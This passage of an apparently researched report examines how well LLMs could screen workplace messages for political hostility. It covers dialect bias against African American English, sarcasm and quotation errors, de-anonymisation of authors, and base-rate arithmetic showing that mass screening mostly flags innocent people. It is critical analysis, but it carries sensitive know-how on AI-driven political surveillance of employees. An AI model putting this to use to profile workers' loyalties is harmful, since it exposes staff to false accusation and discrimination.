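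All this is argument by analogy, because no published study appears to have tested political inference on real workplace messages. The Enron emails, which US regulators seized while investigating the energy company, would be the obvious material for such a test. According to *Vertex Nomination via Content and Context (2012)*, they include everything in the accounts of some 150 employees. Researchers have labelled part of the collection by topic, but those labels don't record how anyone voted.

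Someone with access to a company's messages could properly test a model's guesses about employees' politics by checking them against voter records, without asking anyone how they vote. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US (2026)* matched LinkedIn profiles to voter records in the 33 states that register voters by party, starting from about 12.2 million profiles. It sorted employees into Democrats, Republicans, non-partisans and others, so a test using similar records could include independents. But guessing is partly pointless in those states, because an employer can buy a list showing which party its staff have registered with.

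### Newer models

GPT-4o is two years old, and the models on sale in December 2026 are much more capable. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well these newer models infer political alignment, but a very recent study covers a related task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 72 models could identify who had written a text. In one part of the test, the models had to decide whether a person or an AI had supplied the wording, and whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best current models got both right for 91%.

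Given that progress on one kind of judgment about text, current models can probably infer political alignment more accurately than GPT-4o did. It's hard to guess how much more accurately, because a better model can pick up hints that GPT-4o missed but can't infer a party preference from a message with no hint of one.

The study also tested whether models could name the human author of a text. Given a single text, with no web search or list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. It also named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. This ability depends on training data that includes the person's other writing. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported as unfamiliar.

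Memory of this kind makes the forum results harder to interpret. The debates had been online for years before GPT-4o was trained, and a model that recognizes a Debate.org user may also recall what that user wrote elsewhere, including which party they support. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the models' success came from patterns learned in training that are unrelated to the text being classified. If recall played a large part, the same model would do worse on private messages from people whose writing was not in its training data.

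Workplace messages usually carry the author's name, so a model doesn't have to infer who wrote them. If a chemist has argued about politics online under the same name for ten years, a current model might be able to identify the chemist's views from the name alone, even if the work messages are only about solvents. For a chemist who has never posted anything, the model would have to rely on the messages.

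## Errors that depend on who is writing

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a system correctly classifies 60% of a group that makes up a fifth of the staff, and 85% of everyone else. A manager who sees only the overall accuracy of 80% will not notice the difference.

The best-studied differences concern African American English (AAE, also called AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. In AAE, "he be working" means that he works regularly, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" are grammatical. Researchers can often rewrite a sentence in AAE without changing its meaning, which lets them test whether dialect alone changes the software's output.

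### The same message in two dialects

According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with other tweets. Part of the problem lay with the human labellers, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect.

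LLMs can label text without such examples, but they have similar associations. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) began the current line of research. Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in both dialects and asked them to describe the kind of person who would say such a thing. According to the summary in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), the models were more likely to give AAE writers negative traits such as "dirty" and "lazy." Larger models and training on human feedback did little to reduce this bias.

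Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3-mini, which belongs to the chatbot family that DOGE reportedly used. Törnberg rewrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages from standard American English into African American English (AAE) by applying documented grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't." The models then answered yes-or-no questions about both versions, with no mention of dialect in the prompt. The gap for each question is the share of "yes" answers for the AAE versions minus the share for the standard versions.

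| Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | -0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | -0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Is this person hireable? | -0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Is this person intelligent? | -0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

The models rated the tone professional 77 percentage points less often when the text was in AAE, and the gap for individual models ranged from 15 points to 99. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated the tone professional in 94% of the standard English introductions and in none of the AAE ones. It also associated the AAE writers with prison in 22% of its answers, but never did so for the same introductions in standard English.

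The lower ratings for professional tone could reflect the fact that many offices expect standard English, although Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis. That expectation would not justify the higher anger ratings, because both versions of each message express the same thing. The anger gap is less certain in individual models, and was statistically significant in only 9 of the 19. The 20 messages also all expressed confrontation or frustration, so the test shows that models rate an irritated message as angrier when it is written in AAE, but leaves open whether they would rate a lunch invitation as angry.

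Two features of the method may have made the gaps larger than they would be at work. Törnberg applied the AAE features systematically, while many speakers probably use fewer of them in an office chat. The models also processed ten texts at a time, in a random mixture of the two dialects, which invites comparison. Kondapally and colleagues tested this effect using 2,019 real AAE tweets and standard English versions written by crowd workers. Three models rated the AAE versions as more aggressive and ruder even when each prompt contained only one tweet, though most of the differences were small to moderate. When a prompt contained both versions, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who puts several people's messages into one prompt to save money would create the same conditions.

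Another study of real tweets, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), measured how often dialect changes a label. Six open-weight models labelled 17,479 tweets as positive, negative or neutral, once in the original AAE and once in a standard English translation. The two versions received different labels in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. The two least consistent models also often gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet, so the switch to standard English doesn't fully explain their inconsistency. Among tweets that a model otherwise labelled consistently, dialect still changed the label in 13% to 48% of cases. These figures don't show whether the models labelled the AAE versions more negatively.

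### Why anger matters to a search for hostility

None of Törnberg's 16 dialect questions was about politics, such as whether a writer opposed a president or preferred a party. But the alleged EPA tool was reportedly meant to find hostile language, and a model with that task will probably take tone into account. Suppose the EPA chemist writes, "Nobody at the White House asked us," and a colleague writes, "Ain't nobody at the White House asked us." Both are making the same complaint, but if the model rates the second message as angrier, it is more likely to treat it as hostile.

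Tone should have less influence when the instruction is to identify only the sender's stance on the solvent rule than when it is to judge whether the sender is hostile, because angry and calm opponents of the rule have the same stance.

When software acts on people only after a set number of marked messages, a modest difference in error rates can become a large difference in who gets flagged. Microsoft's insider-risk link, for instance, acts on anyone who sends five marked messages within 24 hours. Suppose two employees each send 40 harmless messages a day, and the software wrongly marks 5% of one person's messages and 7.5% of the other's (both rates are invented). If the errors are independent, the first has about a 5% chance of reaching five marks on a given day, and the second about an 18% chance. An error rate one and a half times as high makes an alert nearly four times as likely.

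### A test with political labels

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, which they describe as the first study of its kind to use real posts. They took about 20,900 tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders whose stance was already known. A program that estimates dialect from wording classed 339 as African American English (AAE). The team compared these with random samples of 339 tweets in standard English, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times.

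Their main measure is the equal-opportunity gap. For the label "against," it is

EO = P(labelled "against" | truly against, AAE) − P(labelled "against" | truly against, standard English)

where P means probability and the bar means "given that." If a model recognizes 80 of 100 Trump critics who write in AAE and 75 of 100 who write in standard English, the gap is 0.80 − 0.75, or 0.05. A gap of zero means equal treatment, and the extremes are −1 and 1.

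For "against," the measure is a difference in sensitivity. The team also calculated it for "in favor." That figure matters more to someone who fears a false accusation, because a model that must choose between the two labels classifies every supporter it misses as a critic.

Dubreuil and colleagues averaged the size of these gaps, ignoring their direction. They did the same for reading difficulty, which they calculated from the length of sentences and words in two other collections of posts.

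| Model | Average gap by dialect | Average gap by reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Falcon | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The dialect gaps are small, and chance could explain much of them. Dividing 339 tweets among three politicians and two stances leaves about 56 for each comparison. If a model labels three-quarters of tweets correctly, its score on a group of 56 would typically vary by about 0.06 in either direction, depending on which tweets are in the group.

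In their results, Dubreuil and colleagues report "very little bias" from dialect. One model, Flan-T5, showed a weak tendency to associate African American dialect with opposition to Trump. In the abstract, however, they write that LLMs show "significant stereotypes" and include this association among them.

Reading difficulty had clearer effects in some models. Mistral was much less likely to recognize opposition to marijuana in simply written posts, with a gap of about −0.4. Mistral, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 tended to label complex posts as favorable to Barack Obama, while Falcon did the reverse. These groups were also small, with 262 posts at each level of difficulty spread over four topics. Still, if newer models have similar biases, two employees with the same opinion of the president could get different labels because one writes longer sentences.

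This study is weak evidence that dialect is harmless in political screening. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and four of them are small. Llama chose neither side for 61% of the tweets about politicians. Most importantly, every tweet in the comparison took a side, whereas most office messages contain no political opinion. The test therefore could not show how often a model wrongly labels such messages as opposition when they are written in AAE.

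It is well established that many LLMs attribute more anger and less professionalism to AAE. It is reasonable to infer that a political screening tool that looks for hostile language would wrongly flag AAE speakers more often, but the only direct test discussed here found little difference by dialect. Settling the question would require giving current models matched office messages in both dialects, including many with no political content, and allowing "unclear" as an answer.

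### What the model knows or guesses about the author

Names had much smaller effects than dialect. In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in 211 short self-descriptions. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but the gap averaged 0.012 and was statistically significant in only one model. Every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 0.031 on average, but rated AAE writers as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to check for and left the less visible one. Microsoft's tool replaces names with pseudonyms for reviewers by default, but this leaves the dialect in the message.

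A party name can change a label much more. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four models classify 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They presented each statement once without a party and once each with the name of the Greens, the Social Democrats, the center-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. In "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy," for example, they added "Greens" after "We," which left the policy unchanged. Across all the statements, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 14 percentage points more likely, and naming the Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17 points more likely.

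Ten human coders who had earlier done the same task were also swayed by party names, but only by those of the Greens and the Freedom Party. The LLMs reacted to the two centrist parties as well. In a statistical model that controlled for differences between statements, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 points for people and 46 points for LLMs.

These models are old, but the newer GPT-4o reacted in much the same way to the names of news outlets. If an employer adds staff members' party registration to the prompt, two people registered with different parties could receive different labels for the same sentence about the solvent rule.

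Models also guess people's politics from very little information. Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 artificial Twitter accounts, 21 of which the platform suspended. A suspended account showed only a name and a picture, but the models still guessed its owner's politics whenever the researchers asked. They were about as accurate for suspended accounts as for active ones, which suggests that they may have relied on the name and picture even when they could read the posts. This evidence is weak because there were so few accounts.

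In the same team's larger test, on real people who had stated their politics in a survey, GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals or moderates. This result seems at odds with the paper's introduction, where Alizadeh and colleagues write that such biases had largely vanished in this group. If an employer used the model to look for opponents of a Republican president, mislabeling conservatives as moderates might do them no harm, but mislabeling them as liberals would put loyal supporters under suspicion.

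Some models assume that people are liberal when given little information about them. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models invent profiles of people, including their politics, from a name or a group label. GPT-4o-mini described 499 of 500 people with male names as liberal, and all 500 with female names. Age labels were the main exception. Given the label "Baby Boomer," Llama 3.1 chose "conservative" every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 90% of the time. Command R+ made 60% of people conservative when the label was "White" and none when it was "Black."

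The task was to invent a person, so it does not show how easily a real message would override the assumption. The risk is greatest when a message has no political content and the instruction does not allow the answer "unclear." Command R+'s answers also suggest a second way dialect could affect a political label, in which a model infers race from dialect and then party from race. None of these studies tested the two steps together.

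Models default to liberal only for some kinds of text. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), several models classified news articles as left, right or center. They tended to err towards the right on articles about elections. On race and racism, all but the GPT model erred towards the left, and on abortion the errors had no clear direction. An employer therefore can't correct for the bias by shifting every score the same way.

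### People writing in a second language

The evidence on second-language writers concerns competence and trust rather than politics. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used 145 emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a reference or a later deadline, or declined a request. Native speakers had rewritten each email, keeping its content. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the writers on five-point scales with no information about who they were.

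All six models rated the learners as less competent and gave them lower scores on a scale that combined "approachable," "trustworthy" and "considerate," the closest this test comes to measuring loyalty. On that scale, the largest gap for any model was 0.38 points, compared with 0.49 for Japanese readers. On competence, GPT-5.4's gap of 0.62 slightly exceeded the readers' 0.57. Competence hardly ever appeared in the models' explanations of their ratings, so a manager who read the explanations would probably miss the problem.

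Typing errors and informal spelling can also make a model infer a position that the text doesn't express. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models passages about two people, with questions that invited a stereotype. The models could answer with either person or "neither". The researchers then added typos or slang spellings, or removed punctuation, and asked again. At realistic levels of such noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its answers, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B changed up to 12%. Three of the four models switched from "neither" to one of the two people significantly more often than the reverse.

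One version of the test added sentence-ending words from other varieties of English, such as "lah" in Singapore and "yaar" in India, which had nearly the same effect as slang. If political labels are affected in the same way, models would more often mistake neutral messages for political ones when the writer is typing in a hurry or speaks one of these varieties. The newest large model would make this mistake much less often than a small, cheap one.

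Results for one language may not apply to another. Some AI-text detectors wrongly flag the work of non-native English writers, whose prose is often more predictable than native speakers'. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native writers of Czech were, on average, less predictable than native speakers' essays.

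## Errors from sarcasm, quotation and missing context

Sarcasm reverses the meaning of a message without changing its words. Sucu and colleagues give the example "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" The writer supports the tax cut if the remark is sincere and opposes it if it is sarcastic. A tool that mistakes the tone reports the opposite of the writer's view, so it can label a critic as loyal or a supporter as disloyal.

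People also have trouble recognizing sarcasm in writing. In 2005 Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues published a study of how well people convey tone by email. One of their examples, quoted in Discover magazine, is "Blues Brothers, 2000—now that's a sequel." To recognize the insult, the reader needs to hear the stress on "that's," see the sender's eyes roll, or know the sender's taste in films. Readers in one experiment still got the tone right 84% of the time. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported a much worse result from Epley and Kruger's work, in which people understood about 75% of voice messages but only 50% of emails, no better than guessing. They were also unaware of their mistakes.

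Emoticons can convey some of the tone that email lacks. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* quotes researchers Thompson and Filik, who concluded that emoticons may mark sarcasm more efficiently than words do. An employer who removes emoticons before analyzing messages therefore loses one of the few signs of tone in writing.

### Sarcasm in political comments

Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, tested 18 models on 3,406 comments from Reddit's main politics forum, half of them labeled sarcastic and half sincere. Reddit users often end a sarcastic remark with "/s" so that nobody takes it literally, and the dataset's creators labeled a comment sarcastic only if it had this mark. Each model received a comment without the mark, along with the earlier posts in the thread, and had to say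 whether the comment was sarcastic.

| Who or what judged the comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A program that always answers "sarcastic" | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 release), no special training | 0.70 |
| A simple classifier that counts word pairs, trained on the collection | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13b, trained on the collection | 0.83 |
| Five people, on average | 0.83 |
| The majority vote of the same five people | 0.85 |

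Even people who could see the thread were wrong about one comment in six. Some of those errors may be in the labels. In the full collection, about 2% of comments are sarcastic but lack the "/s" mark, while only 0.25% have it. The test counts one unmarked sarcastic reply, "ummmm, awesome!", as sincere, so the best model was scored as wrong for calling it sarcastic. Colleagues who know each other well probably use "/s" even less than strangers on Reddit do.

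Missing background knowledge caused other mistakes, including both missed sarcasm and sincere remarks classified as sarcastic. When someone replied "I'm officially an atheist now" to the news that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton, the model took it literally. The joke most likely depends on knowing that Freeman had played God in a film. The model also took "Cause the whole system is rigged" for sarcasm, although many people sincerely believed that about the 2016 election.

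Llama's score of 0.83 would probably not hold for workplace messages. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, trained three older classifiers on six collections of ironic text. The classifiers scored between 0.60 and 0.80 when the training and test texts came from the same collection, but mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 when the texts came from different platforms.

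### What newer models changed

GPT-4's 0.70 is now mostly outdated. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 cheap models in September 2025 on 1,000 AI-written posts about academic papers. The models chose one of five labels for each post, including "sarcastic critique." Half of the posts were sarcastic ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized all 500, and each of the ten best models recognized at least 96%.

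The average model did much worse. The other 500 posts were divided evenly among the five labels. On average, the 59 models recognized 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93% for every other label. One sarcastic post praised a result for holding up in every analysis, "provided participant 12 remains in the sample." Only 12 models recognized the sarcasm, and the rest labelled the post genuine praise.

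Haman's test is also easier than classifying office messages because it includes only posts on which three leading models all agreed, which removes the ambiguous cases. Readers can also recognize the sarcasm in the post about participant 12 from the text alone, since a result that depends on one person is obviously weak, but "Great, another tax cut" contains no such clue.

Results on recorded dialogue are less impressive. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested open models that can process sound and images as well as text. Without special training, the best of them had an average F1 score of 0.63 on one collection of clips, while a much older type of classifier trained for the task reached 0.70. Neither this test nor Haman's included the strongest models now on sale, which would probably do better.

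A newer release can also be worse at detecting sarcasm. Gole and Miranskyy tested three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023. Accuracy fell from 0.59 for the March release to 0.50 for the June release, which labelled almost nothing as sarcastic, then rose to 0.58 for the November release. GPT-4 improved from 0.60 to 0.72 over the same months. In Haman's test, GPT-5 Nano recognized 4.6% of the difficult sarcastic posts, while the older GPT-4o-mini recognized about 26%.

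Price alone doesn't explain the difference between GPT-5 Nano and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 Nano was less than half the price, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite recognized every difficult post and cost only slightly more than GPT-5 Nano, at $1.18 for 50,000 posts compared with $0.98. An employer therefore can't judge a model by its price or release date. The only safe course is to retest the model after every update, using messages whose meaning is known.

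Models can also mistake sincere text for sarcasm, which *SEVADE* (2025) reported as the main error of its system of several AI agents for detecting irony. In *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the LLM treated departures from conventional opinion as a possible sign of sarcasm, which may explain such errors. Its reasoning included the assumption that a writer would favor protecting the environment over discharging sewage, and raised the possibility that lavish praise of Trump's business abilities was mockery of his political ones. This is a particular problem for loyalty inference, because a loyal employee may sincerely praise a policy that most people dislike.

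### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Solvents are toxic" uses the word "solvents," while "'Solvents' has eight letters" mentions it. Quoting someone is also a kind of mention. If the EPA chemist writes, "A caller said the President is a crook," the chemist has reported an insult without making one.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this distinction on pairs of statements. The first statement in each pair was hateful or false, and the second rebutted it while repeating some of its words. In one pair, the first writer called a Covid vaccine "experimental gene therapy" and the second repeated the phrase to say it was inaccurate. The models classified whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language and, in a separate task, whether the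 text itself was hate speech or misinformation. The table shows how often GPT-4, the best model overall, was wrong about the rebuttals.

| GPT-4's error | Rebuttals of hate speech | Rebuttals of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistook mention for use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Labelled the rebuttal itself as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Labelled it as harmful, after better instructions | 1.6% | 4.2% |

The better instructions defined the distinction and stated that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful. They also instructed the model to reason step by step and included worked examples. With these instructions, sensitivity fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for real hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for real misinformation.

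GPT-4 wrongly labelled 25% of the misinformation rebuttals that contained quotation marks, compared with 10% of the others. Few rebuttals contained quotation marks, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that quotation marks protected the writer. The models also made fewer mistakes when a rebuttal used strong words such as "fake" or "lies", so civil servants who correct an error politely would be more at risk of being mislabelled than those who denounce it.

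Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In each pair, one sentence directed a slur at a woman and the other condemned the slur. The best simple classifier got both sentences right in 82% of pairs, and a leading LLM did so in all of them. However, the sentences came from templates, and real quotations are messier.

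Models do not always follow their instructions. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), models were told to block only text that gave practical details of a harmful procedure, but some also blocked requests that merely mentioned one. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which the model Gemma 4 treated "Kill it with fire!", aimed at a government body, as political exaggeration and allowed it.

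All of this assumes that the employer wants to distinguish what employees say themselves from what they quote or report. A tool that looks for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language," as Reuters' source put it, could reasonably flag the chemist's report of the phone call, because the message contains that language.

### Context that work messages lack or hide

Many office messages make sense only as replies. The meaning of "Agreed" or "I'd sign that" depends on the previous message, which is missing when a search returns single messages. Forwarding creates the opposite problem by adding words the sender did not write. Email programs usually place older messages below the new one, so the whole text arrives under the latest sender's name. Sucu and colleagues kept the marks that separated quoted text from each user's own words in the forum posts they studied. An employer who exports messages as plain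 text could easily lose those marks.

Groups also develop language that outsiders misread. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied an extreme case, slurs that members of the targeted community have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. They compared eight AI systems' judgments of 300 posts with those of community members, and none of the systems reliably agreed with the members. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The study used old models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. But even a much better model would have no information about a joke shared only by six people in one laboratory.

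*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted from their speeches. One speaker said, "The implementation has been disappointing and slow. Nevertheless, we must move forward together." GPT-4o predicted a vote against, but the speaker had voted in favor. The model also tended to predict approval when a speech merely mentioned climate policy. Staff at an environmental agency discuss contested policy as part of their job, and those who review how a rule is working will often criticize its implementation, whatever they think of the rule.

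Factual reports cause similar errors. *PolitiSky24* (2025), which labelled political posts on the social network Bluesky, found that models mistook neutral reporting for support when it contained positive words.

*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to label the stance of Arabic tweets as "favor," "against" or "none." The winning system for tweets about women driving had an average F1 score of 0.90 on the first two labels. Its average over all three was only 0.66, which implies a score of about 0.20 for "none," the label that most office messages would need. This may be partly because the ranking ignored "none," so teams had little incentive to get it right, and because only about 34 of the tweets belonged in that category. For tweets about electric cars and school terms, the winner's figures imply a much better score of 0.76 for "none."

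Telling the model more about the sender can help, as the profiles in Sucu's study did, but it also makes the reasoning circular. If a profile describes the chemist as a critic of the administration, the model may treat the chemist's next compliment as sarcasm. The compliment then counts as further evidence of hostility, although it would have counted as evidence of loyalty from anyone else.

### Five invented messages

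The messages below and their circumstances are invented. Suppose an environmental agency asks an LLM whether each sender is hostile to the administration and allows the answers "hostile," "loyal" and "unclear." The labels are guesses about what a tool might answer, not output from a real model.

| Invented message | Likely label | What the sender meant | Fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
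| "Wonderful speech by the President. I feel so much safer about the tap water now." | Hostile, because it sounds sarcastic | Sincere praise | The speech promised money to replace lead pipes, which the sender had requested for years |
| "Yes, he has to go. The sooner the better." | Hostile, or unclear if the tool is cautious | A colleague should see a doctor | The previous message asked whether Dan should have a solvent burn looked at |
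| "'This order is a gift to polluters and the President should be ashamed.' Can you draft a reply by Friday?" | Hostile | A request to answer a letter | The quoted sentence is in a letter from a member of the public |
| "All hail the Supreme Leader, who has approved our travel." | Hostile | A joke about the office manager | The team has used that nickname for the manager since 2019 |
| "If we repeal the limit, expect about 40 more hospital admissions a year in the county." | Hostile, because the administration wants the repeal | An estimate, with no opinion attached | A political appointee had asked for the figure |

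A good current model with careful instructions could avoid some of these errors. In the third message, the quotation marks and the request for a reply together suggest that the sender is quoting someone else. The model could sensibly answer "unclear" for the second and fifth messages, though the previous message in the same conversation would clear up the second completely.

The first and fourth messages are harder to classify because the facts that would settle their meaning aren't in the text. A critic of the President could send the same words about the speech as mockery, and a literal reading would label the critic loyal. Even a more capable model can't identify which of two identical messages is mockery without more information about the senders or the speech.

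Human reviewers have the same problem, although they can ask for more context. Colleagues could confirm the manager's nickname, and the agency's files would contain the appointee's request. A reviewer checking the remark about the speech might find the sender's old requests for new pipes, but the sender could have wanted the pipes and still been mocking the President. The sender could say the remark wasn't sarcastic, but someone who had been sarcastic would have good reason to say the same.

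## Why screening a whole workforce accuses many people wrongly

A system that made few of the errors described so far could still accuse mostly innocent people if it searched a large workforce for something rare, because even a small fraction of the many innocent employees can outnumber the few people it is looking for. The same arithmetic applies to polygraphs and medical tests.

### The formula

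Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are targets, depends on the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate f and the base rate p. A workforce of N people contains pN targets, and the system flags a share s of them, which makes spN correct flags. The other (1 − p)N people are not targets, and the system flags a share f of them, which makes f(1 − p)N wrong flags. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N:

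PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a government department screens 100,000 employees, of whom 1,000 (1%) are hostile by its own definition. Its system has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, roughly in line with GPT-4o's best results on Reddit users. The system flags 800 of the hostile employees and 19,800 of the other 99,000, so only 3.9% of the 20,600 flags are correct.

A much better system, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, flags 950 targets and 4,950 other people, so 16% of its flags are correct. If only 0.1% of the staff are targets, the same system flags 95 of them and 4,995 others, and under 2% of its flags are correct.

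| Base rate | Correct flags if s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 | Correct flags if s = 0.95 and f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 68% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a randomly chosen employee is a target are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 4 for the weaker system, so they become 4 to 99. The flag is evidence, but the starting odds are so low that the flagged employee is still very probably innocent.

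If 0.1% of employees are targets and the system detects 80% of them, half its flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged about one in 1,250 innocent people. GPT-4o's error rate on the forums was more than a hundred times as high. A system that could answer "unclear" would flag fewer people but also miss more targets.

Nobody knows the base rate of disloyalty in any workforce. The Truman program dismissed a tiny share of the employees it screened, which suggests that the lower rows of the table apply to serious disloyalty.

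### How wrong flags build up over messages

The calculation so far treats the verdict on each person as a single test. A system that labels messages has thousands of chances to be wrong about the same person. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, an employee who sends n harmless messages has this chance of at least one wrong flag:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a classifier is right about 99.9% of loyal employees' messages, a loyal employee who sends 2,000 messages in a year, or about eight per working day, has an 86% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. An employer that acted on single flags could end up questioning about 86,000 of 100,000 loyal employees within a year.

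Requiring several flags reduces false accusations less than one might expect. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks people against 1,000 indicators, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people. By the same method, doubling the number of indicators without changing the threshold would raise that to about 83,000.

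Keeping messages for longer also increases the number of people wrongly flagged. At one wrong flag per 1,000 messages, about 5% of employees who send 2,000 messages a year will collect five or more wrong flags in a year. If the employer keeps a second year of messages and leaves the threshold at five flags, the share rises to 37%.

These figures assume that errors are independent, so a wrong flag on one message doesn't make a wrong flag on the next more likely. At work that is often false. A scientist whose project has "climate" in its title, or a team with a mocking nickname for its manager, may set off the same mistake every week. Suppose the average is still one wrong flag per 1,000 messages, but all of them fall on a tenth of the staff, at ten per 1,000. Then only 10% of employees get any wrong flags in a year, instead of 86%, but each of them gets about 20, so nearly all of that 10%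 pass the threshold of five. Pollanen regards calculations that assume independence as conservative, which is true for the chance of reaching a high count such as five, but not for the chance of getting at least one wrong flag.

An employer could instead act on the share of a person's messages that the system flags, so that random errors largely cancel out. Suppose the employer acts only when the system flags at least 0.5% of someone's messages, or 10 in 2,000. If errors are independent and occur in one of every 1,000 messages, only about five loyal employees in 100,000 would reach that level, while someone with 20 flagged messages a year almost certainly would.

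Averaging can't remove errors that repeat, so nearly all of the unlucky tenth in the example above would still be above the threshold. It also misses a person who sends a single revealing message in a year. And it works badly for people who write little. An employee who sends only 100 messages has about a 10% chance of getting a wrong flag, and one is enough to put them above the threshold.

The forum results suggest that errors repeat across the same user's texts. In the filtered Reddit test by Lee and colleagues, a majority vote over each user's texts raised GPT-4o's score only to 0.613. If the errors had been independent, a vote over just eleven texts would have been right about 70% of the time.

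### A common target and a rare one

The base rate is not a problem if the employer only wants to know who disagrees with the government. If half the staff disagree, 80% of even the weaker system's flags are correct. But an employer is more likely to justify the screening by citing something worse, such as sabotage.

Suppose half of the 100,000 employees disagree with the government and 0.1% would sabotage its work. A perfect detector of disagreement flags 50,000 people. Even if all 100 would-be saboteurs are among them, the other 49,900 would never sabotage anything. If saboteurs are no more likely to disagree than anyone else, the detector flags only about 50 of them, which is as many as the employer would expect to catch by flagging half the workforce at random.

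### The polygraph calculation

The same arithmetic applied when the US Department of Energy used polygraphs, which record physiological changes during questioning, to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. The council thought real polygraphs were less accurate.

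| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
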